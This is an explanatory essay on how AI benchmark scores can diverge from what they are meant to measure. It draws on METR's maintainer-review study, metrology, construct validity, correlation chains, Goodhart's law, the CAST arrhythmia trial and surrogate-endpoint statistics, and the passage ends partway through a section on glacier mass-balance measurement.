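# When AI evaluation scores diverge from what they are meant to measure

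## Proxies, direct measures and the quantity of concern

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly judge it by scores, such as how many exam questions a system answers correctly or how many programming tasks it completes so that the tests pass. But they usually want to know something else. A software firm wants programs that work, a hospital wants patients to recover, and a government may want to know whether a system could help someone build a weapon. Finding these things out takes time, money and often access to other people's records, so people use scores instead. Psychologists, doctors and earth scientists studied how such stand-ins fail long before anyone tested a language model (the kind of AI system, trained on large amounts of text, behind chatbots and coding assistants), and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

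### A coding model, judged at three points

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. Each problem begins with an issue, a report of a fault or a request for an improvement. The model changes the project's code, and a program runs tests on the result. If the tests pass, the model earns a point. Scoring this way takes a little computer time, and nobody has to read the code.

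In the projects themselves, a change must also satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project. The maintainer reads the change, submitted as a "pull request" (PR), and decides whether to merge it into the main code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with test results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 changes by five models, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. Because reviewers differ in taste, METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the rates averaged 24 percentage points below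 the test scores. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, while others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported fault.

A merged change may still fail six months later on a machine no reviewer thought of, or add a feature nobody uses. To find out, someone would have to track how the software works for its users and trace each failure back to the change that caused it.

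Each step is closer to what people want from the model and costs more. METR recruited its maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly. The study covers 95 of the 500 problems. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. This limitation favours the tests' side of the comparison.

### Three terms

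The *quantity of concern* is what a decision depends on. For the coding model, it is working software that people can use and maintain. For a cancer drug it may be how long patients live, and for a glacier it may be the mass of its ice. A *proxy* is something easier to measure that people use in place of the quantity of concern. A *direct measure* is a measurement of the quantity of concern that relies on few assumptions.

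Proxies are common. A review of Melissa Charenko's *Climate by Proxy* in the London Review of Books gives the number of citations as a proxy for a scientific paper's significance, and gross domestic product as one for the health of an economy. The review also describes old thermometer records as having "short chains of inference", and a measure can usefully be called more direct when it requires fewer inferences. To conclude that software is better because the tests passed, one has to assume that the tests cover the fault, nothing else broke, other programmers can work with the new code, and somebody needed the change. A maintainer who reads the code checks some of these assumptions but still relies on the rest.

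So directness is a matter of degree. Even METR's maintainers were making hypothetical decisions about old issues, without the automatic checks they would normally have. Their verdict is therefore a less direct measure than a year of use, though more direct than a test result.

A direct measure can be imprecise. The 68% figure means that the maintainers turned down about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. An automatic test gives far more consistent results but may measure the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out that a test can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover.

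The most direct measure is not always the best one to insist on. In the early twentieth century, the climatologist Robert DeCourcy Ward rejected every proxy and accepted only instrument readings. Systematic readings began in the late eighteenth century, in a few parts of Europe and North America, so his rule limited the study of climate to a short period and a small area. It would exclude ice cores, which are proxies that go back nearly 800,000 years.

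### Benchmarks and automatic graders

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon". In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school mathematics word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. When people quote the score, they are talking about the phenomenon, but the benchmark contains only the problems and the scoring rule.

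An *automatic grader* is a program or AI model that scores outputs without a human judge. The simplest kind is exact matching, which Bean and colleagues found in about four-fifths of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed. Developers may use another language model as a judge for tasks with no single right answer, and they write tests for programming tasks. The Terminal-Bench benchmark tests work at a computer's command line. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes each task as consisting of an instruction, a self-contained computing environment and a test script.

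Graders make mistakes in both directions. METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the grader. Graders also reject correct work, because programmers often write a test to check one particular change, and a different but correct solution then fails it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes this fault in tests taken from open-source projects. In a small check of 27 issues, METR found that the grader had rejected valid work on one.

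### Measurand and influence quantity

In metrology, the science of measurement, a *measurand* is the "quantity intended to be measured" (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, entry 2.3). Suppose an engineer needs the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the workshop is at 23 °C, where the rod is slightly longer. Even a flawless reading in the workshop would be of the wrong quantity, so the engineer has to correct for the difference.

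The word "intended" is fairly new in the definition of a measurand. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, an article on the revised vocabulary, concludes that analysts must therefore think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the start. The SWE-bench Verified score is a nearly perfect measure of "the share of changes that pass these tests", but it needs a large correction if the measurand is "the share of issues that the model can resolve to a maintainer's satisfaction". The measurand can also differ from the quantity of concern. For example, an engineer intends to measure a rod's length, but the decision may depend on whether the rod will hold.

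JCGM's entry *2.52 influence quantity* defines the term as a quantity that doesn't affect what is being measured but does affect the relation between the instrument's indication and the result. One of its examples is the temperature of a micrometer, a screw gauge for small lengths. When the micrometer warms up, it gives a different reading for the same rod.

AI tests have influence quantities as well. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the set-up of the computers running a coding test can shift a model's score by several percentage points without any change in the model's skill. This is sometimes more than the gap between the leading models. To deal with this in version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they needed, then chose a setting at which these resources no longer affected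 the results.

### Criterion validity and construct validity

One can at least look up and adjust temperature and memory. Psychologists had a harder problem because they wanted to measure anxiety or intelligence, which nobody can measure directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out two relevant ways to defend a test of such qualities.

*Criterion validity* is how well a score agrees with, or predicts, an outside outcome that matters. The investigator tests people, measures the outcome independently for the same people, and computes the correlation. Psychologists call this predictive validity if the outcome comes later, and concurrent validity if the two measurements are taken together. It doesn't matter what the test looks like. An employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as Cronbach and Meehl remark, but a score on a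 block test may predict something the employer does care about. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames predictive validity as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. METR's comparison is a study of criterion validity, with the maintainers' decision as the criterion.

*Construct validity* is how far a test measures the concept it claims to measure. Investigators need to examine it when no outside outcome is an adequate standard for judging the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to describe how well the test predicts sweating, but not to show that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might instead measure academic ambition. Ambition becomes an unlikely explanation if the scores also correlate with other people's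 ratings of "tenseness" and with an established anxiety scale, but not with career aims or social class. No single result is conclusive, so investigators accept an interpretation for as long as it fits the results as a whole.

Psychologists themselves often fall short of this demanding standard. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers carry out the programme Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

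### Why a thermometer is easier

*Calibration* means comparing a convenient measure with a better one in order to correct the convenient one. A laboratory can put an ordinary thermometer and a reference thermometer in the same bath, note the difference at several temperatures, and correct every later reading. "Reasoning ability" has no reference instrument, and nobody has a model that contains a known amount of it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarks, unlike rulers or scales, measure abstract constructs for which no definite metric exists. It borrows a framework that separates the loose background idea from a worked-out definition, and both from the instrument and its readings. Two laboratories that disagree about a model's reasoning may mean different things by the word, so checking the instrument and the readings, as they would for a temperature, may not settle the disagreement.

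Temperature was once in a similar position. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, the idea began with the observation that some objects feel hotter than others, and the first evidence for the mercury column was that it roughly agreed with the human hand. Observers then found that they agreed with one another more when they used the mercury, and that a given material melted at nearly the same reading each time. Eventually a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands. By then, disagreement with the hand, the original criterion, was no longer much evidence against the thermometer.

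Tests of reasoning might develop in the same way, but they are still at an early stage. When two of them disagree, no theory yet shows which test is at fault, or whether the concept of reasoning is. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

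METR's figures already allow a narrower kind of calibration, in which a test score is converted into a rough estimate of what maintainers would accept. The conversion applies only to that criterion, and because it is based on five models and three projects, it could be wrong for a new model that behaves differently.

### When the proxy moves and when it stays still

Many decisions turn on a change, such as whether a new version is better than the last. There are then four possibilities.

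| | Quantity of concern changes | Quantity of concern stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy changes** | Change detected, if direction and size agree | Spurious change |
| **Proxy stays the same** | Missed change | Stability correctly shown |

In a *missed change*, the quantity of concern changes but the proxy does not show it. For example, a firm's customer-service chatbot might answer 96 of 100 test questions correctly in spring. Over the summer, its developers teach it to ask for missing details, and it starts solving many more customers' problems. In autumn it still answers 96 correctly, because every test question already contains all the details.

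In a *spurious change*, the proxy changes but the quantity of concern does not. For example, an AI legal assistant might go from 60% to 75% on a bar exam because its developers got it to write answers in the format the grader expects, while the lawyers who use it get the same advice as before. Influence quantities are one source of such changes, and JCGM's entry *4.22 variation due to an influence quantity* covers the case where the reading shifts but the measured value does not. Cronbach and Meehl argue that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but does not improve their work in school, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability.

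If maintainers' acceptance rate were always exactly 24 points below the test score, the score would be too high but would still track every improvement. METR found that acceptance rose more slowly than the scores, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank when METR included only models that had been the best at their release, and METR treats the evidence for a slower rise as weak.

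### Valid for one decision and not for another

Whether a benchmark is valid depends on how its scores will be interpreted and used. Shepard (2016) explains that the professional standards for educational and psychological testing tie validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, so the same test can have good evidence supporting one use and none supporting another.

A test score that is 24 points too high for two coding models may still help someone choose between them, but it will mislead someone who wants to hand over a project's issues without human review and needs to know how many of the changes will be sound. METR accordingly does not advise against using benchmarks to compare models. Comparisons can also mislead, however, when models differ in something that the tests ignore. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, was substantially weaker in code quality than the Anthropic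 models in the same study.

A third person, such as a developer who has just changed a model's training, may only want to check whether anything broke. Rerunning a narrow test can help with this, and *EvalSafetyGap* accepts that a benchmark can be useful in this way even when it is unsuitable as a label for a broad capability. A benchmark can be unsuitable as a broad label for mundane reasons. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is fair evidence of how it would do on similar problems, but it is a poor guide to whether the model can do arithmetic with large numbers.

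## Why a correlated proxy can still mislead: statistics and clinical trials

METR had test results and maintainers' decisions for the same pieces of code. Often, though, nobody has measured the proxy and the quantity of concern together, so people link them through a third measure. A developer may know that a benchmark score agrees fairly well with experts' ratings of a model's answers, and that experts' ratings agree fairly well with how much the answers help users. Those two facts don't guarantee that the benchmark score agrees even a little with how much the answers help users.

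### Correlation along a chain

The correlation coefficient, r, describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Let x be the benchmark score, y the experts' rating and z the help that users get. If x correlates with y at r₁, and y with z at r₂, then the correlation of x with z lies somewhere between

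r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

The rule appears in an exercise that Kendall set in 1948, according to *Non transitivity of correlation for random vectors in dimension 3*, and *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* gives a short derivation. If all three quantities are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the benchmark score splits into r₁y, the part that the rating y predicts, and a remainder uncorrelated with the rating. Helpfulness splits in the same way into r₂y and its own remainder. The predictable parts contribute r₁r₂ to the correlation between the score and helpfulness, and the covariance of the two remainders contributes the rest. That covariance is not determined by r₁ and r₂, but it is limited by them. The remainders have variances 1 − r₁² and 1 − r₂², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the absolute value of their covariance is at most √((1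 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Suppose both known correlations, r₁ and r₂, are 0.7, which most people would call strong. Then r₁r₂ is 0.49 and the square root term is 0.51, so the correlation between benchmark and helpfulness can be anything from −0.02 to 1. If both are 0.5, the range is −0.5 to 1. A positive correlation is certain only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1. When the two are equal, each has to exceed about 0.71. Even if both are 0.9, the correlation between benchmark and helpfulness could be as low as 0.62.

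*Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains this geometrically. A correlation behaves like the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6 degrees. If y is at that angle from x, and z is the same angle further in the same direction, then x and z are about 91 degrees apart, just past a right angle. If z is instead at that angle from y but back towards x, it points in the same direction as x.

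A benchmark can correlate with expert ratings, and those ratings with the benefit to users, even when the benchmark and the benefit are uncorrelated. Suppose experts give equal weight to accuracy and clarity, which vary equally and independently from model to model. A benchmark that measures accuracy perfectly will correlate with the ratings at 0.71. If users already know the facts and benefit only from clarity, their benefit will also correlate with the ratings at 0.71. But it will have no correlation with the benchmark, because accuracy and clarity vary independently.

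*When is correlation transitive* argues that correlation carries along a chain on average if the variables are in some sense "generic". For example, if the parts of the first and last variables that the middle one doesn't explain are uncorrelated, the correlation between the first and last is r₁r₂, or 0.49 when both links are 0.7. So a chain of correlations is some evidence when there is nothing better. But people don't choose benchmarks at random. They tend to leave out what a program can't easily grade, which may be what users care about.

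### Many models at one date, one model over time

Suppose someone measures both benchmark scores and users' results for several models and finds a very high correlation. There is then no need to infer the relationship through an intermediate measure. But the correlation still describes differences between models, and a developer usually wants to know about a change within one model.

Consider four imaginary models and a retrained version of the best one.

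| Model | Benchmark score | Users' tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 |
| B | 55 | 42 |
| C | 70 | 54 |
| D | 85 | 66 |
| D after retraining | 90 | 64 |

For models A to D, the correlation is exactly 1, and each five-point increase in score corresponds to a four-point increase in the percentage of tasks users complete. The developers then retrain D on questions that resemble the benchmark, and its score rises to 90. Based on the four original models, users should complete 70% of their tasks at that score, but they complete 64%, slightly fewer than before the retraining. With the retrained model added to the data, the correlation is still 0.99.

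The models in the original comparison differed in size and amount of training, which tend to raise everything at once. None of them had been retrained on exam-like questions, which is a different kind of change. To find out whether the score tracks this kind of change, the developers would need to take both measurements on several models before and after such retraining.

Dismissing a score because it correlates weakly with users' results can also be a mistake. Among models of nearly equal ability, the correlation may be very weak because random error hides the small differences between them. A large improvement in any one model could still show up clearly in both its score and its users' results.

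### Picking the highest score

Even a proxy that is right on average will flatter whatever someone picks because of it. Let Q be the quantity of concern and P the proxy, and suppose that

P = Q + error.

Let Q follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ_Q². Let the error be normal too, independent of Q, with mean 0 and variance σ_E². The covariance of Q and P is then σ_Q², because the error contributes nothing to it, and the variance of P is σ_Q² + σ_E². For normal variables the expected value of Q at a given P lies on a straight line through the two means, and the slope of this line is the covariance divided by the variance of P. So

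expected Q given P = μ + [σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)] × (P − μ).

The fraction in brackets is less than 1 whenever there is any error, so a high score suggests that quality is above average, but by less than the score is.

Suppose models' true quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a test's error also has a standard deviation of 10. Because the variances are equal, a model's expected quality is halfway between its score and the average, so a model that scores 80 has an expected quality of 65. If a buyer tests 20 such models and chooses the top scorer, the winning score averages 76.4 over many repetitions, while the winner's true quality averages 63.2. The best of the 20 models, which the buyer often misses, has an average quality of 68.7. If the buyer tests 100 models, the winning score averages 85.5 and the winner's true quality averages 67.7. The wider search finds a better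 model on average, but the score overstates its quality by about 18 points, up from 13.

This can also make a model appear to change when it hasn't. If the buyer tests the winner of the 20 again with new questions, and therefore a new error, its score will fall by about 13 points on average.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of reasoning systems, calls this the form of the problem that seems easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. The formula above is that correction, but applying it requires the variance of the error. Repeating the test lets one estimate the error that varies between repetitions, but not an error that recurs every time, such as a grader's fixed preference for confident answers.

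The distribution of the errors also matters. If they are normally distributed, a higher score always means higher expected quality. But suppose that one model in a hundred has a fault that adds 100 points to its score whatever its quality, on a scale with no upper limit. Nearly every model that scores above 120 will have the fault, and the average quality of this group will be close to 50, the same as if the buyer had chosen at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. It distinguishes a "weak" case, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a "strong" one, in which it does harm.

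### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this can go wrong into four forms.

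- *Regressional*: choosing a high value of the proxy also means choosing a large error, as the buyer of the top-scoring model did. *Embedded Agency* has the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: selection reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was built for, and its readings then stop tracking storm damage. (A test on which models already score close to 100% has a comparable limit.)
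- *Causal*: someone acts on the proxy, or on something that drives it, and the action doesn't carry through to the goal. A teacher who alters the marks on an exam raises the marks and teaches nobody anything.
- *Adversarial*: other people, with aims of their own, exploit the proxy. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

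Manheim and Garrabrant define all four forms as effects of optimisation, but for the regressional and extremal forms the optimisation can be very mild. Someone only has to select options with high proxy values, without trying to raise the proxy or changing anything in the world. A buyer who reads a league table will encounter the regressional form even if every developer is honest and has never heard of the test. The extremal form can occur without any selection, as when a gale exceeds the limit of a wind gauge. The causal form requires an intervention, and the adversarial form requires a second party who responds to the measure.

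It is debatable whether the regressional form counts as Goodhart's law. In the example of the 20 models, the buyer's choice doesn't change the correlation between score and quality. The buyer has only read too much into one score. The classification is still useful in practice because the forms need different remedies. A second test with fresh questions corrects the buyer's overestimate, but it won't help a developer whose model has learned a habit that both tests reward.

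Answer length may correlate with quality without improving it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how long answers could tend to be good only because informative answers tend to be long. If so, developers who train a model against a score that favours length would get longer answers of the same quality.

Manheim and Garrabrant give a less obvious example of the causal form, in which the action is not cheating. Pupils sit two tests whose scores correlate, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests in general. A teacher then coaches the whole class in test-taking. Scores may rise on both tests, and the pupils may be no worse off, but the coaching has reduced the differences in test-taking skill that helped make the scores correlate. Each test now predicts the other less well than it did in the teacher's old data.

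### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when people act on a proxy, because investigators can assign treatments at random and count deaths. A *surrogate endpoint* is a marker that investigators measure in a trial in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes.

After a heart attack, many patients have ventricular premature beats, extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart. Fleming and DeMets (1996) report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that these rhythm disturbances are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats effectively, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic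 disturbances. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States came to take these drugs, although no follow-up trial had established whether reducing the extra beats also reduced deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to measure deaths. Recruitment began in June 1987 at 27 centres. Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, lists a plan to randomise 4,400 patients. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six premature beats an hour with mild symptoms or none, and had hearts that pumped less strongly than normal.

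Before the main trial, doctors openly tried the drugs on each patient to find one that improved the marker. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) says that 2,309 patients entered this phase and that a drug suppressed the extra beats of 1,727 of them, or 75%. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* gives the required suppression as 80–90%. Only patients whose extra beats were suppressed were then randomly assigned to active drug or placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they had. The trial therefore tested the marker under favourable conditions, because everyone in it had already shown the improvement that was supposed to save lives.

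By 30 March 1989, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April. In 1991 they published the final count, which covered an average follow-up of ten months. The totals below come from NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study*, and the sudden-death counts come from Fleming and DeMets.

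| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from all causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Sudden deaths, from disturbed rhythm | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |

The drugs therefore caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were the kind the drugs were meant to prevent. Deaths from shock after a new heart attack were also more common among patients on the drugs (1.5% against 0.4%, according to Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I*).

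The investigators kept testing moricizine but changed the protocol to try to enrol patients at higher risk. They stopped this part of the trial in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

The error was causal. Extra beats and deaths went together among untreated patients, but this did not mean that removing the beats with a particular drug would remove the risk, just as the line through models A to D did not predict what retraining would do to D. A noisy marker or chance would not explain the result well, because the doctors had measured the suppression in each patient, and the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death in the preliminary report ran from 1.6 to 4.5. The preliminary report leaves open whether the result applies to other patients who might take these drugs, including those with severe symptoms.

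Fleming and DeMets describe other cases. At one year, 50% of patients who took quinidine, a drug for another rhythm disorder, were in normal rhythm, compared with 25% of those who didn't, but the drug raised mortality from 0.8% to 2.9%. Milrinone improved the heart's output and patients' capacity for exercise, but 29% of patients taking it died, compared with 23% on placebo. An analysis of 50 trials of older methods of lowering cholesterol found 9% fewer deaths from coronary heart disease but 24% more from other causes, for a net increase of 1% in deaths.

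Surrogates sometimes predict the real outcome correctly. In a Scandinavian trial that Fleming and DeMets also report, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Low-dose diuretics lowered blood pressure and improved survival. Because Fleming and DeMets chose their cases as a warning, we can't use their list to estimate how often surrogates fail. It does show that cholesterol can be a good surrogate for one treatment and a bad one for another.

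### Prentice's criteria

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) gives the standard criterion for when a marker can safely substitute for the true outcome. A test of whether treatment affects the marker must also be a valid test of whether treatment affects the true outcome.

He then turns this definition into conditions that investigators can check. His version uses death rates over time. For a single follow-up, with marker S, treatment Z and death D, the main condition is

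P(D | S, Z) = P(D | S).

This condition means that once the marker's value is known, knowing which treatment the patient had doesn't improve the prediction of death. All of the treatment's effect on death has to pass through the marker. If the condition holds and a treatment doesn't change the distribution of the marker, each marker value carries the same risk and is equally common in both groups, so the death rates must be equal. Any treatment that changes the death rate must therefore also change the distribution of the marker.

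Ruling out a spurious change in the marker requires two further conditions. First, the marker must carry some information about death, so P(D | S) must vary with S. Second, the treatment must not shift some patients to safer marker values and others to more dangerous ones so that the effects cancel exactly. Prentice considers it harmless to exclude this case in most applications, though the exclusion needs a justification.

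CAST violates the main condition. If patients with the same number of extra beats had faced the same risk on drug and placebo, and fewer beats had meant a lower risk, the treated patients should have died less often than those on placebo, but they died more than twice as often. The drugs must have added a separate danger, at least for patients with certain numbers of extra beats.

Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the condition is to meet, even in an ordinary case. Investigators wanted to judge screening programmes by the number of advanced cancers, without waiting years for deaths. This works only if two requirements are met. First, women without a diagnosis of advanced cancer must have the same death rate from breast cancer whether or not they were screened. "Advanced" must therefore be a wide category that leaves out only cancers with hardly any risk. Second,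 women with such a diagnosis must also have the same death rate in both groups. This requires a narrow category, because in a wide one the screened women would have the milder cancers. The two requirements conflict, and there may be no definition that meets both.

A marker can also be a good surrogate in one comparison but not in another. Prentice writes that blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when investigators compare two blood-pressure drugs, but is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories might be an adequate surrogate for lung cancer when comparing educational programmes to prevent the disease, but would be useless for judging a pill meant to prevent it.

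### The surrogate paradox

In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a marker whose better values are correlated with better outcomes, but makes the outcome worse. The arrhythmia drugs are the usual example.

An obvious explanation is a side effect. Suppose a drug adds three weeks of life through the marker but takes away eight through damage elsewhere, for a net loss of five. Averages can mislead even when the drug has no side effects and the marker does cause the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) states the paradox in terms of average causal effects and stresses that a positive average effect of the marker on the outcome does not rule it out.

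Suppose a drug affects survival only through a marker, which it raises by 2 points in three-quarters of patients and leaves unchanged in the rest. In the patients who respond, each extra point shortens life by one week. In the others, each extra point would lengthen life by five weeks. The drug's average effect on the marker is +1.5 points, and the average effect of one extra point on survival is a gain of half a week (three-quarters of −1 plus a quarter of +5). Multiplying the two suggests that the drug extends life by about five days on average. But it actually shortens life by an average of a week and a half, because three-quarters of the patients lose two weeks and the rest, who would have benefited from a higher marker, gain nothing.

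*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, taken from work by Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox. First, in both the treated and control groups, the chance of surviving beyond any given time must rise with the marker. Second, the treated group must be at least as likely as the control group to exceed any given value of the marker. Third, among patients with equal marker values, the treated must do better than the untreated. If all three hold, a benefit on the marker implies a benefit on the outcome.

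To compare patients at equal marker values, investigators need to know how patients on the new treatment fare, which is what they hoped to avoid measuring. The corresponding condition for a retrained model is that, at any given benchmark score, it helps users at least as much as the old model did, and nobody can confirm this from benchmark scores.

### Validation across many trials

Statisticians have raised serious objections to Prentice's criteria. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Molenberghs et al. (2002) point out that the criteria are hard to verify and match Prentice's own definition exactly only when the endpoints are binary, such as dead or alive. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria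 "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

Part of the difficulty is that a common test of a marker depends on the size of the trial. Investigators adjust the treatment's effect on the outcome for the marker and accept the marker if the effect is no longer statistically significant. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists this as the last of its four conditions. But the effect may lose significance only because the trial is too small to detect it, so investigators can accept a bad marker. In a very large trial, they can also reject a good marker because a tiny effect remains.

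Adjusting for a marker is also not equivalent to holding it fixed by experiment. A patient's general frailty, for example, might affect both the marker and survival. Treated and untreated patients with the same marker value may then differ in frailty, even though the trial assigned treatments at random. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that, for reasons like this, a marker can meet the criteria without any causal link between the treatment's effect on the marker and its effect on the outcome.

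Prentice himself was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept as he had defined it, and wrote that data would typically not settle whether his conditions hold without an argument from biology. His criteria can still be defended as an account of what investigators assume, whether or not they can test it, when they use a marker in place of an outcome. An investigator who cannot defend that assumption can still report the marker as a result in its own right.

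The more practical response has been to use many trials. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that this avoids the weak statistical power of a single trial and a hard-to-verify assumption about the two treatment effects. Suppose twelve trials of related cancer drugs have each measured how long the drug delayed tumour growth and how long it extended life. Each trial can be plotted as a point on a graph of the effect on survival against the effect on growth. If the points lie close to a line, investigators can use the effect on growth in a thirteenth trial to predict the effect on survival, with a margin of error. They can also calculate how large the effect on growth must be for the predicted survival benefit to be clearly above zero.

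*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls this "trial-level" surrogacy, which differs from the correlation among patients, where those whose tumours grow slowly live longer. Each point on the graph is the result of a randomised change, so the graph is evidence about whether changes that improve the marker also improve the outcome. A correlation among patients, or among models at one date, leaves that open. The graph also gives an estimate of how far off the marker is likely to be, rather than a verdict of valid or invalid.

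The method requires a dozen trials that measure survival before a later trial can skip measuring it. The line is also less reliable the less the new drug resembles the old ones. Trials of twelve drugs that slow tumours in the same way can't show the side effects of a drug that works differently, and new kinds of drugs are often the ones people most want to judge quickly. Fleming and DeMets would accept markers in the smaller, earlier trials that test whether a drug has any effect and deserves a large trial. In the large trial, they want the true outcome measured, except in the rare cases where earlier work has rigorously validated the marker.

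## Glacier measurements: one body of ice, several instruments

Investigators in a drug trial can count deaths, even if it takes years, but glaciologists cannot weigh a glacier. They estimate its mass from stakes in the ice, maps of its height and its gravitational pull on satellites. Each method relies on different assumptions, but all of them concern the same ice, so if the results differ by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption is wrong.

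### Four ways to measure mass balance

A glacier gains mass mainly from snow. It loses mass mainly by melting and, where it ends in water, by *calving*, when icebergs break off its front. Its *mass balance* is the gain minus the loss over a period, usually a year. Glaciologists often give it in metres of water equivalent (m w.e.), the depth of water that the gain or loss would make if spread evenly over the glacier. One metre of water equivalent is 1,000 kilograms per square metre. For whole regions they use gigatonnes (Gt), each a billion tonnes, the mass of a cubic kilometre of water.

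The traditional method uses stakes and snow pits. *Comparison of direct and geodetic mass balances on a multi-annual time scale* (Fischer, 2011) describes how it works in Austria. Observers drill stakes into the lower part of the glacier and read them at the end of September. If two more metres of a stake stick out than a year earlier, and the ice has a density of 900 kg per cubic metre, that spot has lost 1.8 m w.e. Higher up, where snow survives the summer, observers dig down to the previous autumn's surface and measure the depth and density of the snow above it. Three metres of snow at 500 kg per cubic metre is a gain of 1.5 m w.e. The observers then draw contour lines between the points to estimate the balance of the whole surface, assuming that the points represent the areas in between. The method leaves out calving and any melting inside or beneath the glacier.

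An *elevation model* is a digital map of surface height, made from overlapping photographs, radar or laser measurements. Researchers subtract an earlier model from a later one to get the change in volume, then multiply by a density to get the change in mass. They rarely measure this density. Fresh snow can be as light as 100 kg per cubic metre and ice as heavy as 917, so they often use 850 as a compromise. If a glacier gains one metre of the lightest snow just before the second survey, the true gain is 0.1 m of water equivalent, but the conversion gives 0.85 m. Over decades most of the loss is ice, so the error is small. *Community estimate of global glacier mass changes from 2000 to 2023* (GlaMBIE Team, 2025), an international comparison of all the main methods, used a density margin of ±60 kg per cubic metre for long periods but ±480 for periods shorter than a year.

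Researchers who use elevation models must also assume that the flow of ice only moves mass around within the glacier. High on the glacier, the surface can sink even where snow has piled up, because ice has flowed downhill. Researchers can therefore use the change in height to estimate the balance of the whole glacier, but not the melting at any one point.

*Altimetry* uses laser or radar pulses from a satellite to measure height along narrow tracks. It gives results as often as monthly, but researchers have to extrapolate to the ice between the tracks, and they need the same density assumption.

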